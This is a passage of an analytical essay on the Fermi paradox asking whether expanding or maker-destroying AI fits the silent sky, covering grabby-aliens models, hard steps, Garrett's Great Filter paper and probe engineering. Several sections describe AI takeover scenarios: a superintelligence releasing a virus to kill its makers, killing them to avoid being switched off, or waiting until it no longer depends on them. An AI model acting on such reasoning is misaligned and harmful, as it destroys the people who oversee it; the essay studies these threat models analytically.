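In a universe that is half filled, this gives the following results, if a region becomes visible as soon as the first light from it arrives:

| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Warning from a billion light years away | Filled regions we should expect to see | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 billion years | about 690 | practically zero |
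| 0.5 | 1 billion years | 4.9 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 111 million years | 0.26 | 77% |
| 0.99 | 10 million years | 0.02 | 98% |

If galaxies filled with machines looked different from others, Kipping's slow case would be hard to reconcile with our ordinary-looking sky. Slow expansion would have to be rare or too subtle for us to notice. Ivliev says infrared surveys leave the second possibility open. But if machines spread at close to the speed of light, they could have filled half the universe and we would probably still see no sign of them.

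Olson's SIA calculation doesn't assume that the universe is half filled. It gives the chance that at least one expanding civilisation is visible as 1 − (u/c)³, where u is the expansion speed and c is the speed of light. That chance is 87.5% if civilisations expand at half the speed of light and about 3% if they expand at 99% of it. A search of very distant galaxies could test this. The survey by Griffith and colleagues covered about 100,000 nearby galaxies, but the regions these civilisations occupy could lie billions of light years away.

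### The "grabby aliens" model

Hanson, who proposed the Great Filter, has used the same selection effect to explain why humanity appeared when it did. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) defines a "grabby" civilisation as one that expands steadily, visibly changes the regions it controls and prevents civilisations like ours from arising there. The definition does not require a grabby civilisation to be biological.

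The argument begins with the physicist Brandon Carter, who asked in 1983 why humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's lifetime of about ten billion years. He assumed that the pace of evolution is unrelated to the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually took far less than ten billion years to evolve, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually took about ten billion years, the match with the Sun's lifetime would be a coincidence. But if it usually takes far longer, most planets run out of time, and the rare successes tend to come fairly late. Carter concluded that our evolution must have included at least one "hard step", a necessary step that would normally take longer than the planet has.

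The chance of completing one hard step is roughly proportional to the time available, T, so the chance of completing n of them is proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance of producing advanced life.

Hanson and colleagues estimate n from the Earth's history. On a planet where all the steps succeed, each step takes the same time on average, however hard it is, and the time left over at the end has the same average length. The Earth should be habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total. About 1.1 billion of these remain, which suggests about four hard steps. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion, which suggests twelve or thirteen. They take six as their middle estimate and treat anything from three to twelve as plausible.

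These numbers make humanity look very early. About 95% of stars will last longer than the Sun, some of them 2,000 times as long. With six hard steps, a planet that stayed habitable 100 times as long as the Earth would have a trillion times the chance of producing advanced life. Nearly all advanced life should therefore appear in the distant future, around small stars that burn slowly. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of it would appear after today, unless there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stayed habitable for more than 50 billion years. Even if no planet lasted longer than ten billion years, six hard steps would put us among the earliest 11%.

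Their explanation is that observers like us can arise only before grabby civilisations fill the universe. If that will happen soon, we have to be early. The explanation works for any kind of life on any kind of planet.

They then estimate the model's three parameters. They infer the number of hard steps from the Earth's history. They estimate how often grabby civilisations appear from today's date, assuming that humanity has some chance of producing one within about ten million years and that our date is typical of when they begin. They infer the expansion speed from the fact that we see no grabby civilisations. Slower expansion would make us more likely to see the regions they control, and most visible regions would look much larger than the full Moon, so speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit the evidence badly.

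On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Given the galaxy density Hanson and colleagues use, neighbouring civilisations would be roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light years apart. If our descendants expand too, they should meet another civilisation in about 200 million to two billion years. If they don't, the other civilisation has to cover the whole distance, which takes roughly twice as long.

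In the model, quiet civilisations would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to 1 before we should expect even one besides ours to have existed in our galaxy. Before we should expect one to be active now, the ratio would have to be more than ten million to 1, even if quiet civilisations last a million years. If quiet civilisations often turn grabby, our galaxy has probably never had one besides ours. If they almost never do, the galaxy may have had many, but our own descendants are unlikely to spread far.

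### Were the steps really hard?

The main challenge to the model comes from Earth science. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) considers five of the most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals, and humans. People usually think these steps were hard because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues argue that each could have been likely once conditions allowed it. The early Earth, for example, had too little oxygen for animals or humans. If the planet took billions of years to develop the necessary conditions, we would appear late even if no step was improbable.

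Carter had dismissed the idea that intelligence evolves easily because he could think of no reason for it to have been delayed so long. Slow changes to Earth's surface would be such a reason. If Mills and colleagues are right, civilisations like ours may be common on planets that are old enough. They say they have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a disproof of it.

Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on Overcoming Bias, that each step might have waited for the right conditions. But he argues that this doesn't explain why the major steps are spread fairly evenly through the Earth's history, or why the gaps between them are about as long as the time that life has left. He thinks this would be a remarkable coincidence without hard steps. He also points out that if planets readily produce civilisations, something else must explain why the universe looks empty.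 There would have to be an enormous obstacle between our stage and visible expansion, which Mills and colleagues do not discuss.

The point about even spacing is weaker than it looks, because hard steps produce equal gaps only on average. In any single history, the gaps should vary a good deal. If five hard steps had occurred, the longest of the four gaps between them would be less than three times the shortest in only about one case in ten. Mills and colleagues report that the real gaps differ by a factor of only two to three, so the Earth's history is rather more regular than the hard-steps model predicts. Hanson's point about the obstacle ahead is much stronger, though civilisations that prefer not to spread would also explain the emptiness.

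Overcoming Bias' *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* quotes and answers Kipping's objections to the grabby model. Kipping thinks planets around small red stars are probably uninhabitable, in which case humanity isn't surprisingly early and no deadline is needed to explain its timing. Hanson replies that ocean worlds should avoid most of the problems of such planets. But Lingam and colleagues found that technological intelligence may be much less likely to arise in oceans than on land, so ocean worlds may not make humanity's timing surprising after all.

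Kipping also objects that no experiment could disprove the claim that grabby aliens travel close to the speed of light. Hanson answers that we could measure their speed if we ever saw them, and that we will learn much sooner from engineering how fast such travel can be. That seems a fair reply about speed. But the model also relies on high speed to fit an empty sky, so the empty sky isn't separate evidence that grabby civilisations exist.

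The argument from how early we appeared also depends on how we reason about observers. Tristan Cook rebuilt the model and compared several approaches. Overcoming Bias' *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* reports that he could not reproduce the finding that the self-sampling assumption (SSA) implies grabby civilisations in our future. Hanson disputes this criticism but praises the analysis as careful.

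If Mills and colleagues are right, the grabby model loses its main evidence. Kipping's 2026 calculation of how few launches would fill the universe is unaffected, because his model makes no assumption about hard steps or about why humanity appeared when it did.

### Common in the universe, rare in each galaxy

Expanding AI could therefore be common across the universe and still be invisible from Earth. Olson's models in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) were similarly consistent with either expanding civilisations that we cannot observe or none at all.

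Distance explains why we don't see AI from other galaxies, but not why no AI has filled ours from within. At a tenth of the speed of light, one launch per million galaxies would be enough to half-fill the universe, and a much higher rate would probably have filled our own galaxy long ago. If every galaxy produced 10,000 civilisations, as in the earlier example, only one civilisation in ten billion could have launched such machines. If the machines travelled near the speed of light, it would be one in ten trillion. Either civilisations are far rarer than 10,000 per galaxy, or something stops almost all of them from sending machines to other galaxies.

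## AI that destroys its makers

Advanced AI might itself stop civilisations from spreading. *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey, 2023), written for the intelligence community, raised this possibility, and Michael Garrett turned it into a calculation a year later. If civilisations usually die soon after they develop AI, only a few exist at any one time, and we should not expect to find them. But an AI that kills its makers may outlast them, and it may spread more easily than they would have.

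### Why Garrett expects civilisations to be short-lived

*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) assumes that other technical civilisations arise in our galaxy and that AI, and later superintelligence, is a natural early stage in their development. It then describes two ways AI could end these civilisations.

The first scenario doesn't require superintelligence. Rival groups put AI in charge of weapons, it makes decisions faster than people can follow, and a conflict escalates far beyond what anyone intended. A nuclear war that began this way could destroy the AI along with its makers. In the second scenario, AI becomes superintelligent and no longer needs its makers. They use energy and space, so an AI that prioritises efficient computing might treat them as a nuisance and release a deadly engineered virus. Garrett doubts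 that merging with machines would save them, because a biological body needs a lot of upkeep and offers an AI very little in return.

Settling other planets would give a civilisation some protection. If AI destroyed the population of one planet, survivors on the others could learn from the disaster. The civilisation could also test dangerous systems in isolation at a remote outpost. Garrett's central claim is that settlement comes too late. Building AI is mainly a problem of computation, while energy and materials limit space travel, and nobody has solved the medical and political problems of living beyond Earth. Superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, but a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades or centuries. Garrett expects other civilisations also to develop AI well before they can settle other planets, so he thinks nearly all of them collapse while they still live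 on one planet. He concludes that a civilisation remains detectable for only 100 to 200 years.

He puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation:

civilisations at any one time = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 × L

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Planets suitable for life that form each year | 0.1 | Astronomy; fairly well established |
| Fraction of them that produce a detectable civilisation | 0.1 | Assumed; some biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller |
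| Years for which a civilisation stays detectable (L) | 100–200 | Assumed, from humanity's progress with AI and space travel |
| Civilisations at any one time | 1–2 | Calculated |

If the galaxy had only one or two civilisations, searches would almost certainly find nothing, because radio telescopes cover only a small patch of sky at a time.

The calculation shows that short lifetimes would fit the silence, but not that AI causes them. Anything else that ended civilisations within 200 years would give the same result. Rarer life would also fit the silence. If one suitable planet in a million produced a civilisation, instead of one in ten, there would be only 0.1 civilisations at a time even if each lasted a million years.

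The lifetime is also the least certain of the numbers. It depends on which of two technologies develops faster, and the only evidence comes from one planet where both are still developing. Humans invented radio around 1900, so a lifetime of 100 to 200 years would end between 2000 and 2100, and we have already outlived the lower figure.

I am also not convinced that settlement would help much against a hostile superintelligence, though it might well save a species from a war on its home planet. Garrett himself thinks machines would be especially well adapted to space, and an AI that could kill everyone on one planet could presumably follow the survivors to the next.

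### The machines would outlive their makers

Garrett's numbers imply that a new civilisation appears about once a century. Over ten billion years that makes 100 million civilisations, or 50 million if none could arise in the first half of that time. Nearly all of them would be extinct by now, but if their AIs survived and spread, we should have noticed them.

We can use the formula E = N × a × s × v to estimate the largest possible value of s, the share of AIs that spread. N is 100 million, and a is 1 because Garrett treats AI as a natural stage for every civilisation. If we would have noticed half of the AIs that spread, as in the earlier example, the silence would be very surprising unless s were no more than about 6 in 100 million. So nearly every AI must die with its makers or stay where it is.

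Hanson noticed this problem long before Garrett's paper. In a blog post about disasters that might lie ahead of humanity, he remarked in brackets that an unfriendly superintelligence could not explain the silence, "because that should be visible". Lewis (2015) developed the remark into an argument in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the great filter*. He argued that an AI that kills its makers and spreads across the galaxy has itself passed the Great Filter, even though its makers did not.

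The fear that the Great Filter lies ahead of us conflicts with the fear that civilisations are usually destroyed by an AI that then spreads through space. If the filter lies ahead, most civilisations at our stage never produce anything that expands, so a spreading AI cannot be their usual end. Very few civilisations can have reached our stage if spreading AIs usually destroy them, because otherwise we would see the AIs.

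Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, reached the same conclusion in "Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters", which Lewis credits as an earlier and fuller treatment. (A light cone is, roughly, the region that anything starting from one place could ever reach.) She argues that an AI disaster can wipe out a species without preventing the colonisation of space, since a superintelligent AI would presumably be better at that than its makers.

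Lewis also posted his argument on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, as *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI). One reader there doubted that anybody had seriously defended the view Lewis was attacking. That view would still leave us to explain why every machine civilisation stays at home, instead of why every biological one does. Garrett has since defended a similar view.

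Walton's recent version of the objection is about timing. If the AI also dies, it has to die after killing its makers but before any of its machines leave for another star, which he finds contrived. Ivliev agrees with Garrett that the danger is real, but thinks it is hard to explain why a civilisation with AI and industry that run without help would not send out at least a few quiet probes or archives.

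Several of Lewis's readers replied that an AI expanding at almost the speed of light would be invisible until it arrived. That could explain why we see no AI coming from distant galaxies, but it is a much weaker explanation for why we see none from our own. Such an AI could cross the Milky Way in little more than 100,000 years, and most of Garrett's 100 million civilisations would have died much longer ago than that, so any AI that destroyed them would have had time to reach us.

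### Could both perish nearly everywhere?

Garrett's proposal still works if the AI usually perishes too, or never leaves its planet, but it is unclear whether either could happen often enough. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) quotes a test that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2008: a technology can be the Great Filter only if virtually every sufficiently advanced civilisation discovers it and the discovery almost always leads to disaster.

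War is the most natural candidate, since it can destroy factories and computers as well as people. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* shows how even a small yearly risk would end nearly every civilisation if it continued for long enough. Suppose a million people or groups could each end civilisation, and each has a one in a billion chance of doing so each year. The total risk is then about 0.1% a year. Half of all civilisations would be gone after 700 years, and only one in 10^24 would remain after 56,000 years.

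An AI-driven war has far less time in which to destroy a civilisation, because the danger to the machines falls once some of them have left the planet. If the risk were 0.1% a year, 82% of civilisations would survive for 200 years. For only 6 in 100 million to survive that long, the risk would have to be about 8% a year. Humanity has had nuclear weapons for about eighty years, and at 8% a year our chance of surviving that period would have been about 1 in 800. This comparison isn't decisive, because only survivors can make it, and giving AI control of weapons could make war much more likely than it has been so far. Still, it seems unlikely that nearly every civilisation would face a risk as high as 8% a year.

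The war must also leave nobody who could try again. If 90% of attempts to develop AI end in war, but survivors rebuild after half of those wars and face the same odds, about 18% of civilisations eventually succeed, rather than 10%. Hanson thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage avoids a devastating war or ecological collapse. At that rate, 100 of Garrett's 100 million civilisations would still avoid both.

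Garrett's engineered virus is a much worse candidate than war. It would kill the makers and leave the machines untouched.

That matters less if the machines can't maintain themselves. Computers need electricity, spare parts and eventually new chips, and chips need mines, refineries and complicated factories. An AI that killed everyone who ran these would stop working when its supplies ran out. Garrett accepts that AI may depend on its makers at first, but finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would.

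This explanation therefore works only if the disaster happens after AI can kill its makers but before it can manage without them. An AI that plans ahead would have an obvious reason to wait, and its makers would shorten this period every time they automated a mine or a power station. I can imagine some civilisations ending this way, through an accident or an AI that was clever in some ways and foolish in others. I find it much harder to believe that all but six in 100 million did, given that each would have automated its industry in its own order and at its own pace.

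Finally, the AI might survive but have no use for anything beyond its planet. A reader of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* imagined an AI instructed to keep everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It might stimulate everyone's brains directly, find a way to blow up the Sun to complete its task, and then shut itself down. Another reader replied that an AI trying to maximise its chance of success would still send out probes, in case the Sun had somehow survived or aliens tried to restore it. Such an AI could always find another precaution to take, unless its goal included a stopping point.

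An AI could have a goal with a natural stopping point, but such goals fit badly with Garrett's reason for expecting AI to kill its makers. An AI that kills them because it wants their energy and space should also want the energy and space around other stars. An AI that killed them by accident, or to stop them from switching it off, might not. But even if only one AI in a thousand had an open-ended goal, Garrett's 100 million civilisations would have produced 100,000 such AIs.

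Even if all three explanations worked together as independent dangers, each would have to stop about 99.6% of the civilisations that reached it. A single cause that applied to every civilisation would be more convincing. One of Lewis's readers suggested that every technological civilisation eventually performs a physics experiment that unforeseeably wrecks its planet. This would pass Bostrom's test, and it would destroy the machines whatever their goals were. But nobody has evidence that such an experiment exists, and the filter would be physics rather than AI, even if AI helped civilisations reach it sooner.

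Garrett's explanation is easier to believe if civilisations are rarer than he assumes. If only 1,000 have ever existed in our galaxy, up to 6 in 1,000 of their AIs could have spread without making the silence very surprising. But their rarity would then already explain most of the silence.

### Is the filter behind us or ahead?

The silence puts an upper limit on the chance that lifeless matter leads to visible expansion, but we can't tell from it which steps are difficult. Hanson suggested that there might be eleven difficult ones: finding the right planet, about nine steps in biological evolution, and a last step in which a species like ours avoids destroying itself or permanently banning colonisation. If each had a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of all eleven happening around a given star would be 1 in 10^22. That would be enough to explain why they don't seem to have all happened around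 any of the billion trillion (10^21) stars in the visible universe.

Suppose we discover that one of the biological steps is easy. The remaining ten have to make up the missing factor of 100. If the last step accounted for all of it, our chance would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. If it was easier for life to reach our stage, the rest of the path must be harder, so Hanson thought that evidence of extraterrestrials would probably be bad news.

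Bostrom agreed, and hoped that searches for life elsewhere would find nothing, according to Centauri Dreams' *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (2008). He also warned that a filter in our past would not make us safe. If only one star in 10^22 ever produced a species like ours, the silence would be unsurprising whether such species had a 90% or a 10% chance of surviving. Lewis makes the same point about AI, using an example in which a planet has a one in a googol chance of producing intelligence and an intelligent species has a one in ten chance of getting through an intelligence explosion.

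If we found that life had started independently on Mars, we should think that more planets reach our stage, and therefore that something is more likely to stop civilisations after that point. AI takeover complicates the usual reading of this as bad news for us, because whatever stops civilisations must also stop their machines. The discovery would be a reason to worry more about wars and other disasters that leave nothing behind, and slightly less about an AI that kills us and spreads. It is less clear how large either change should be. As Sandberg and colleagues argued, we are so uncertain about how life begins that the apparent absence of aliens is mostly evidence about that.

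### Four explanations compared

A worked example makes it easier to see what the silence implies for AI on Earth. Consider four hypotheses about civilisations in our galaxy:

- **Makers spread:** civilisations are common, and they usually survive AI and expand.
- **AI spreads:** civilisations are common, but AI usually replaces its makers and then expands.
- **Both perish:** civilisations are common, but they and their AI usually die before expanding.
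- **Rare:** hardly any civilisations arise at all.

Suppose that before looking at the sky we give a probability of 30% to makers usually spreading, 20% to AI usually spreading, 10% to both usually perishing and 40% to civilisations being rare. Suppose also that in the first two cases only one civilisation in 100 reaches our stage early enough to see an untouched sky, while in the other two practically all of them see one. To update the probabilities, we multiply each by the chance of seeing an untouched sky in that case, then divide by the sum of the four products, which is 0.505.

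| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of silence | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers spread | 30% | 1% | 0.6% |
| AI spreads | 20% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Both perish | 10% | 100% | 19.8% |
| Rare | 40% | 100% | 79.2% |

The silence nearly eliminates the first two hypotheses, but it reduces their probabilities by the same factor, so "makers spread" is still one and a half times as likely as "AI spreads".

These hypotheses are about other civilisations, but we want to know what will happen to ours. If civilisations are rare, we can't learn from the silence what happens to the few that do arise. We can therefore divide the probability of "Rare" among the three outcomes in the original ratio of 3 to 2 to 1.

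| Outcome for humanity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| We survive and spread | 50% | 40% |
| AI replaces us and spreads | 33% | 27% |
| We and our AI both perish | 17% | 33% |

The risk that everything perishes roughly doubles, while survival and AI takeover both become a little less likely. Observations of the sky provide almost no evidence about which of those two is more likely, so that evidence has to come from studying AI.

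*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues from the silence that, unless we are unique, something must limit growth soon after our stage, so we should worry about an unknown filter rather than about AI that consumes everything. In the example, the silence cuts the probability of "AI spreads" from 20% to 0.4%. But the chance that AI replaces us falls only from 33% to 27%, because we may well be unique, or nearly so, in which case the silence is not evidence that we are safe.

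The exact balance between survival and takeover depends on my assumption that both kinds of expansion are equally visible. If surviving makers usually left most stars alone, while AIs that had killed their makers used everything, the silence would be stronger evidence against takeover. If those AIs often never expanded beyond their planet, it would be weaker evidence. Nobody knows which is more likely, so equal visibility seems a reasonable starting assumption.

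### Grace's argument for a late filter

The example has so far ignored how many civilisations each hypothesis contains. That number matters a great deal under the self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses with more observers like us. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, compared three possible worlds with the filter in different places. A late filter lets many planets reach our stage before stopping them, so it leaves far more observers in our position than an early filter, which stops most planets before that stage. SIA therefore implies that the filter is probably ahead of us.

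Suppose that 1,000 civilisations reach our stage under each of the first three hypotheses, and only one does if civilisations are rare. The number that matters is how many of them also see silence, as we do.

| Hypothesis | Civilisations at our stage | Those that see silence | Probability with SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers spread | 1,000 | 10 | 2.8% |
| AI spreads | 1,000 | 10 | 1.9% |
| Both perish | 1,000 | 1,000 | 94.9% |
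| Rare | 1 | 1 | 0.4% |

The probability of "Both perish" rises from 20% to 95%, and that of "Rare" falls almost to zero. The chance that AI replaces us and spreads is now only about 2%, so anyone who accepts Grace's argument should worry far more about whatever could destroy humans and machines together than about AI takeover.

The table assumes that expansion does not prevent later civilisations from arising. If it does, the 990 civilisations that would have seen machines never exist. This makes no difference under SIA, because ten civilisations still see silence under each of the first two hypotheses. But it matters a lot under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which tells us to reason as if we were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist. If the machines travel so fast that nobody sees them coming, every remaining observer of our kind sees silence, so silence is no evidence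 against expansion and the probabilities return to 30%, 20%, 10% and 40%.

Grace later compared three rules for reasoning about our own existence, at most one of which can be right. According to the abstract in Synthetic Zero's *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), all three imply that human extinction is a greater risk than we would otherwise think, although the result for one rule, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), varies with some of the other assumptions.

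SIA's role here is surprising because people often use it to escape the older doomsday argument, which holds that we are more likely to find ourselves among the first hundred billion or so humans if not many more will ever live. SIA cancels this effect by favouring worlds with more people. *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* considers why it doesn't also cancel the version with a filter. We already know we are at the human stage, and a late filter leaves more civilisations at that stage without adding any later observers to offset them in SIA's weighting.

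*[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* records a change of mind from objecting to Grace's argument to accepting it. *SIA won't doom you* records the opposite change, from seeing no flaw in the argument to rejecting it because it ignores time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and the silence points to a filter only if other civilisations reached our stage long enough ago for us to notice what they did next. SIA might instead favour a galaxy in which thousands of civilisations are reaching our stage now, with no disaster ahead of them. This is possible but would require an extraordinary coincidence, since almost none of them could have arrived a few million years earlier.

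A bigger problem may be that SIA also favours the idea that we live in a computer simulation, as one of Lewis's readers pointed out. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that simulated people outnumber real ones like us by a billion to one. SIA multiplies those odds by a billion, so being simulated becomes about 1,000 times more likely than not. If we were simulated, our sky would be part of the simulation, and it would be very hard to infer anything about a real galaxy from its emptiness.

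SIA's pessimism can be tested against at least some evidence. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (Olson and Ord, 2021) finds that SIA lowers our estimates both of the chance that a civilisation like ours survives to expand and of the highest speed at which it could do so, because rare or slow expansion leaves more room for observers like us. Even a survey of distant galaxies that found nothing could reverse part of this effect. For example, if civilisations expanded slowly, we should be able to see large regions they had occupied, so finding none would count against slow expansion. Olson and Ord consider the remaining shift strong enough to test. SIA's prediction will have been a bad one if our descendants easily spread between galaxies at close to the speed of light.

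## AI that cannot travel between the stars

AI might be common but unable to travel between the stars. With the values from the earlier example, at least 994 of every 1,000 AIs would have to be confined to their own star systems for the silence to be unsurprising, so this explanation requires an obstacle that stops nearly all of them. Surveys would probably miss most such AIs, even if each had enclosed its star, so the lack of detections isn't evidence against this explanation.

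### The energy for a launch

Ivliev's ten-kilogram probe would have a kinetic energy (½mv²) of 4.5 × 10^13 joules, or 12.5 gigawatt-hours, at 1% of the speed of light and a hundred times as much at 10%. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) puts humanity's total power use at 20 trillion watts. At that rate, humanity uses the equivalent of the slower probe's energy in 2.3 seconds and the faster probe's in just under four minutes.

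A real launch would take more energy, because the probe has to carry fuel to stop. At these speeds its mass at launch is e^(v/u) times its mass on arrival, where v is its speed and u is the speed of its exhaust. A very good fission rocket might have an exhaust speed of about 4% of the speed of light. The table also assumes that the launcher wastes half its energy.

| | 1% of light speed | 10% of light speed |
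|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy of the 10 kg | 4.5 × 10^13 J | 4.5 × 10^15 J |
| Launch mass with braking fuel | 13 kg | 124 kg |
| Energy for the launch | 1.2 × 10^14 J | 1.1 × 10^17 J |
| Time at humanity's present power | 6 seconds | 1.5 hours |

Nobody knows how to build a nuclear rocket this small. But a probe a thousand times heavier would still need less than two hours of humanity's energy use at the lower speed, and about two months of it at the higher, so energy can't be what stops an AI from travelling between the stars.

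### Dust, braking and distance

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) addresses the much harder problem of whether one civilisation could send a probe to every galaxy it could ever reach.

In their answer, Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people can eventually do deliberately anything that happens in nature, and that machines can take over any task people can do. Cells copy themselves and brains think, so under the first assumption, self-copying machines and AI are possible. An acorn can weigh as little as a gram and still grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore allow 30 grams for the part of the probe that copies itself, including its AI. Their more cautious figure is 500 tonnes, from a detailed design Robert Freitas published in 1980.

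Under the second assumption, the power to launch probes comes from solar collectors built with material from Mercury. Automated mines start with one square kilometre of solar panels and throw what they dig up into space, where other machines turn it into collectors that power more mining. Even if each batch takes five years to process and put in place, the planet has been used up after 31 years and a Dyson sphere surrounds the Sun. Fixed launchers, such as magnetic guns, then fire the probes, which need fuel only for braking.

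| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass (30 g version) | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the energy (30 g) | The same (500 tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

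The spare probes allow for collisions. Armstrong and Sandberg suppose that a probe can survive an impact with the energy of a grenade. A dust grain of 1.5 billionths of a gram has that energy when struck at 99% of the speed of light. On the longest journeys, a probe would take about 3.4 such hits on average and only one in 31 would get through, so they assume that 40 are sent to be safe.

They say dust and rocket efficiency are the weakest parts of the design, and both appear as exponents in the calculation. With ten times as much dust, the longest journeys would need more than 500 trillion probes per galaxy instead of 40. If the fission rocket were half as efficient, its launch mass would rise from about 31 tonnes (before rounding up) to 9,600 tonnes.

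Neither problem is nearly as bad inside a galaxy. A probe at 1% of the speed of light could survive a grain 120,000 times heavier, about the size of a grain of sand, and such grains are much rarer than fine dust. A five-light-year trip is also nearly three billion times shorter than the longest journey in the calculation. Dust is far denser between stars than between galaxies, which is a serious worry for very fast probes, but slow ones have a large safety margin. Halving the rocket's efficiency would raise the slow ten-kilogram probe's launch mass only from 13 to 14 kilograms. Machines might therefore be able to cross their own galaxy even if they couldn't reach others.

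The difficulty with slow travel is that the probe must still work when it arrives. A journey of five light years takes 50 years at 10% of the speed of light and 500 years at 1%. Voyager 1 was still transmitting more than 45 years after its launch in 1977, but nobody has shown that a computer can last for 500 years.

### Do copies of copies wear out?

In Tipler's scheme the probes cross the galaxy in about 20,000 hops, so those that reach the far side are roughly 20,000th-generation copies. Chyba and Hand suggested that copying errors might turn some probes into predators. Errors might also build up until no probe worked. If each copy had a 0.1% chance of a flaw that stopped it from copying itself, any one line of descent would have a 0.999^20,000 chance of getting across, or about two in a billion.

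That calculation leaves out the other lines of descent. If every working probe makes two copies and one copy in a thousand fails, the number of working probes still almost doubles each generation, and the failed copies leave no descendants. A flaw that does no harm at first is more dangerous, because every descendant inherits it and further flaws can accumulate.

The standard reply to the problem of copying errors is error correction. A probe can carry several copies of its blueprint, compare them bit by bit and keep the majority value. For example, the blueprint might have a trillion bits, each with a one in a million chance of flipping between rounds of copying.

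| Copies of the blueprint | Wrong bits per generation | Wrong bits after 20,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 20 billion |
| 3 | 3 | 60,000 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10^-11 | 0.0000007 |

Seven blueprints would be light enough to carry. Armstrong and Sandberg note that DNA can hold about 9 × 10^20 bits per gram, and at that density all seven would weigh less than a hundred-millionth of a gram.

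The table assumes that bits flip independently. A burst of radiation could damage every copy at once, and a fault in the circuit that compares them could corrupt the result each time. Even with a perfect blueprint, a worn tool may make a slightly worse tool. The probe can guard against this by measuring its parts against something that never wears, such as the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, and by scrapping copies that fail a test. Self-improving AI is a harder problem because it rewrites its own program on purpose, and a majority vote doesn't separate bad changes from good ones.

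Life is some evidence that repeated copying need not end in failure. At one division a day, a line of bacteria would have gone through more than a trillion generations since life began. Natural selection kept those lines going but also changed them a great deal, so the bigger risk for a probe's designers may be that their machines evolve into something different.

A careful designer could avoid most copying errors by aiming probes straight at distant targets, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, so that only two or three generations separate any star from home. An AI could also avoid copying altogether by sending one slow ten-kilogram probe to each of the galaxy's 300 billion stars. This would take about 3.5 × 10^25 joules, which a Type I civilisation uses in 110 years, and some of the probes would have to last for ten million years. Physics would therefore keep an AI in its own neighbourhood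 only if it ruled out both reliable copying and very durable machines.

### The parts that are hard to make

Most of a probe's mass should be easy to replace. Some asteroids are largely iron and nickel, and Ellery thinks a probe could build a whole nuclear reactor from materials on the Moon. Ellery also suggests looking for traces of alien mining in the Solar System.

Computer chips are probably the hardest part for a probe to make when it copies itself. They need silicon with impurities below about one part in a billion, and the machines that print circuits on it contain thousands of precise parts. A probe could bring chips from home, but the supply would run out. With ten kilograms of chips and ten grams in each copy, it could have 1,000 descendants, and expansion would stop there even if the probes could make everything else.

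Nuclear fuel is scarce rather than complicated. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that uranium makes up about one part in 100 million of Mercury, and only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that their fission rocket burns. At those concentrations, the three kilograms of fuel in the slow probe would require processing about 40 million tonnes of rock, roughly the mass of an asteroid some 300 metres across. A mine that handled a tonne a second would need about 15 months. Sunlight could power the mine. A probe that braked against the galaxy's magnetic field might not need the uranium, though nobody has tried braking this way.

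If making chips requires a large factory, an AI can send one. Launching 500 tonnes at 1% of the speed of light would take all of humanity's power for about three days, and launching a million tonnes would take about 18 years. A Type I civilisation could launch the million tonnes in two weeks. Ivliev adds that perfect self-copying isn't necessary, because repair, salvage, spare modules and partial copying would together be enough for a slow expansion. Manufacturing looks like a much more serious difficulty than energy, but a bigger payload could solve it.

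### Would expansion leave gaps?

Working probes might still miss us. Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, compared the settlement of the galaxy to percolation, the way a liquid seeps through porous rock. The model assumes that settlers can travel only a limited distance at a time, and that messages between stars take so long that each colony soon develops its own culture. That culture founds more colonies with probability P, and otherwise it stops.

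The result depends on whether P is above a critical value, which would be about 0.31 if the stars formed a cubic grid with six neighbours in range of each. Well below the critical value, settlement dies out after a limited number of colonies. Well above it, colonies fill almost everything except small pockets surrounded by colonies that lost interest. Near it, both the settled and the empty regions can be enormous, and the Earth could be in an empty one, but there is no obvious reason for P to be close to the critical value.

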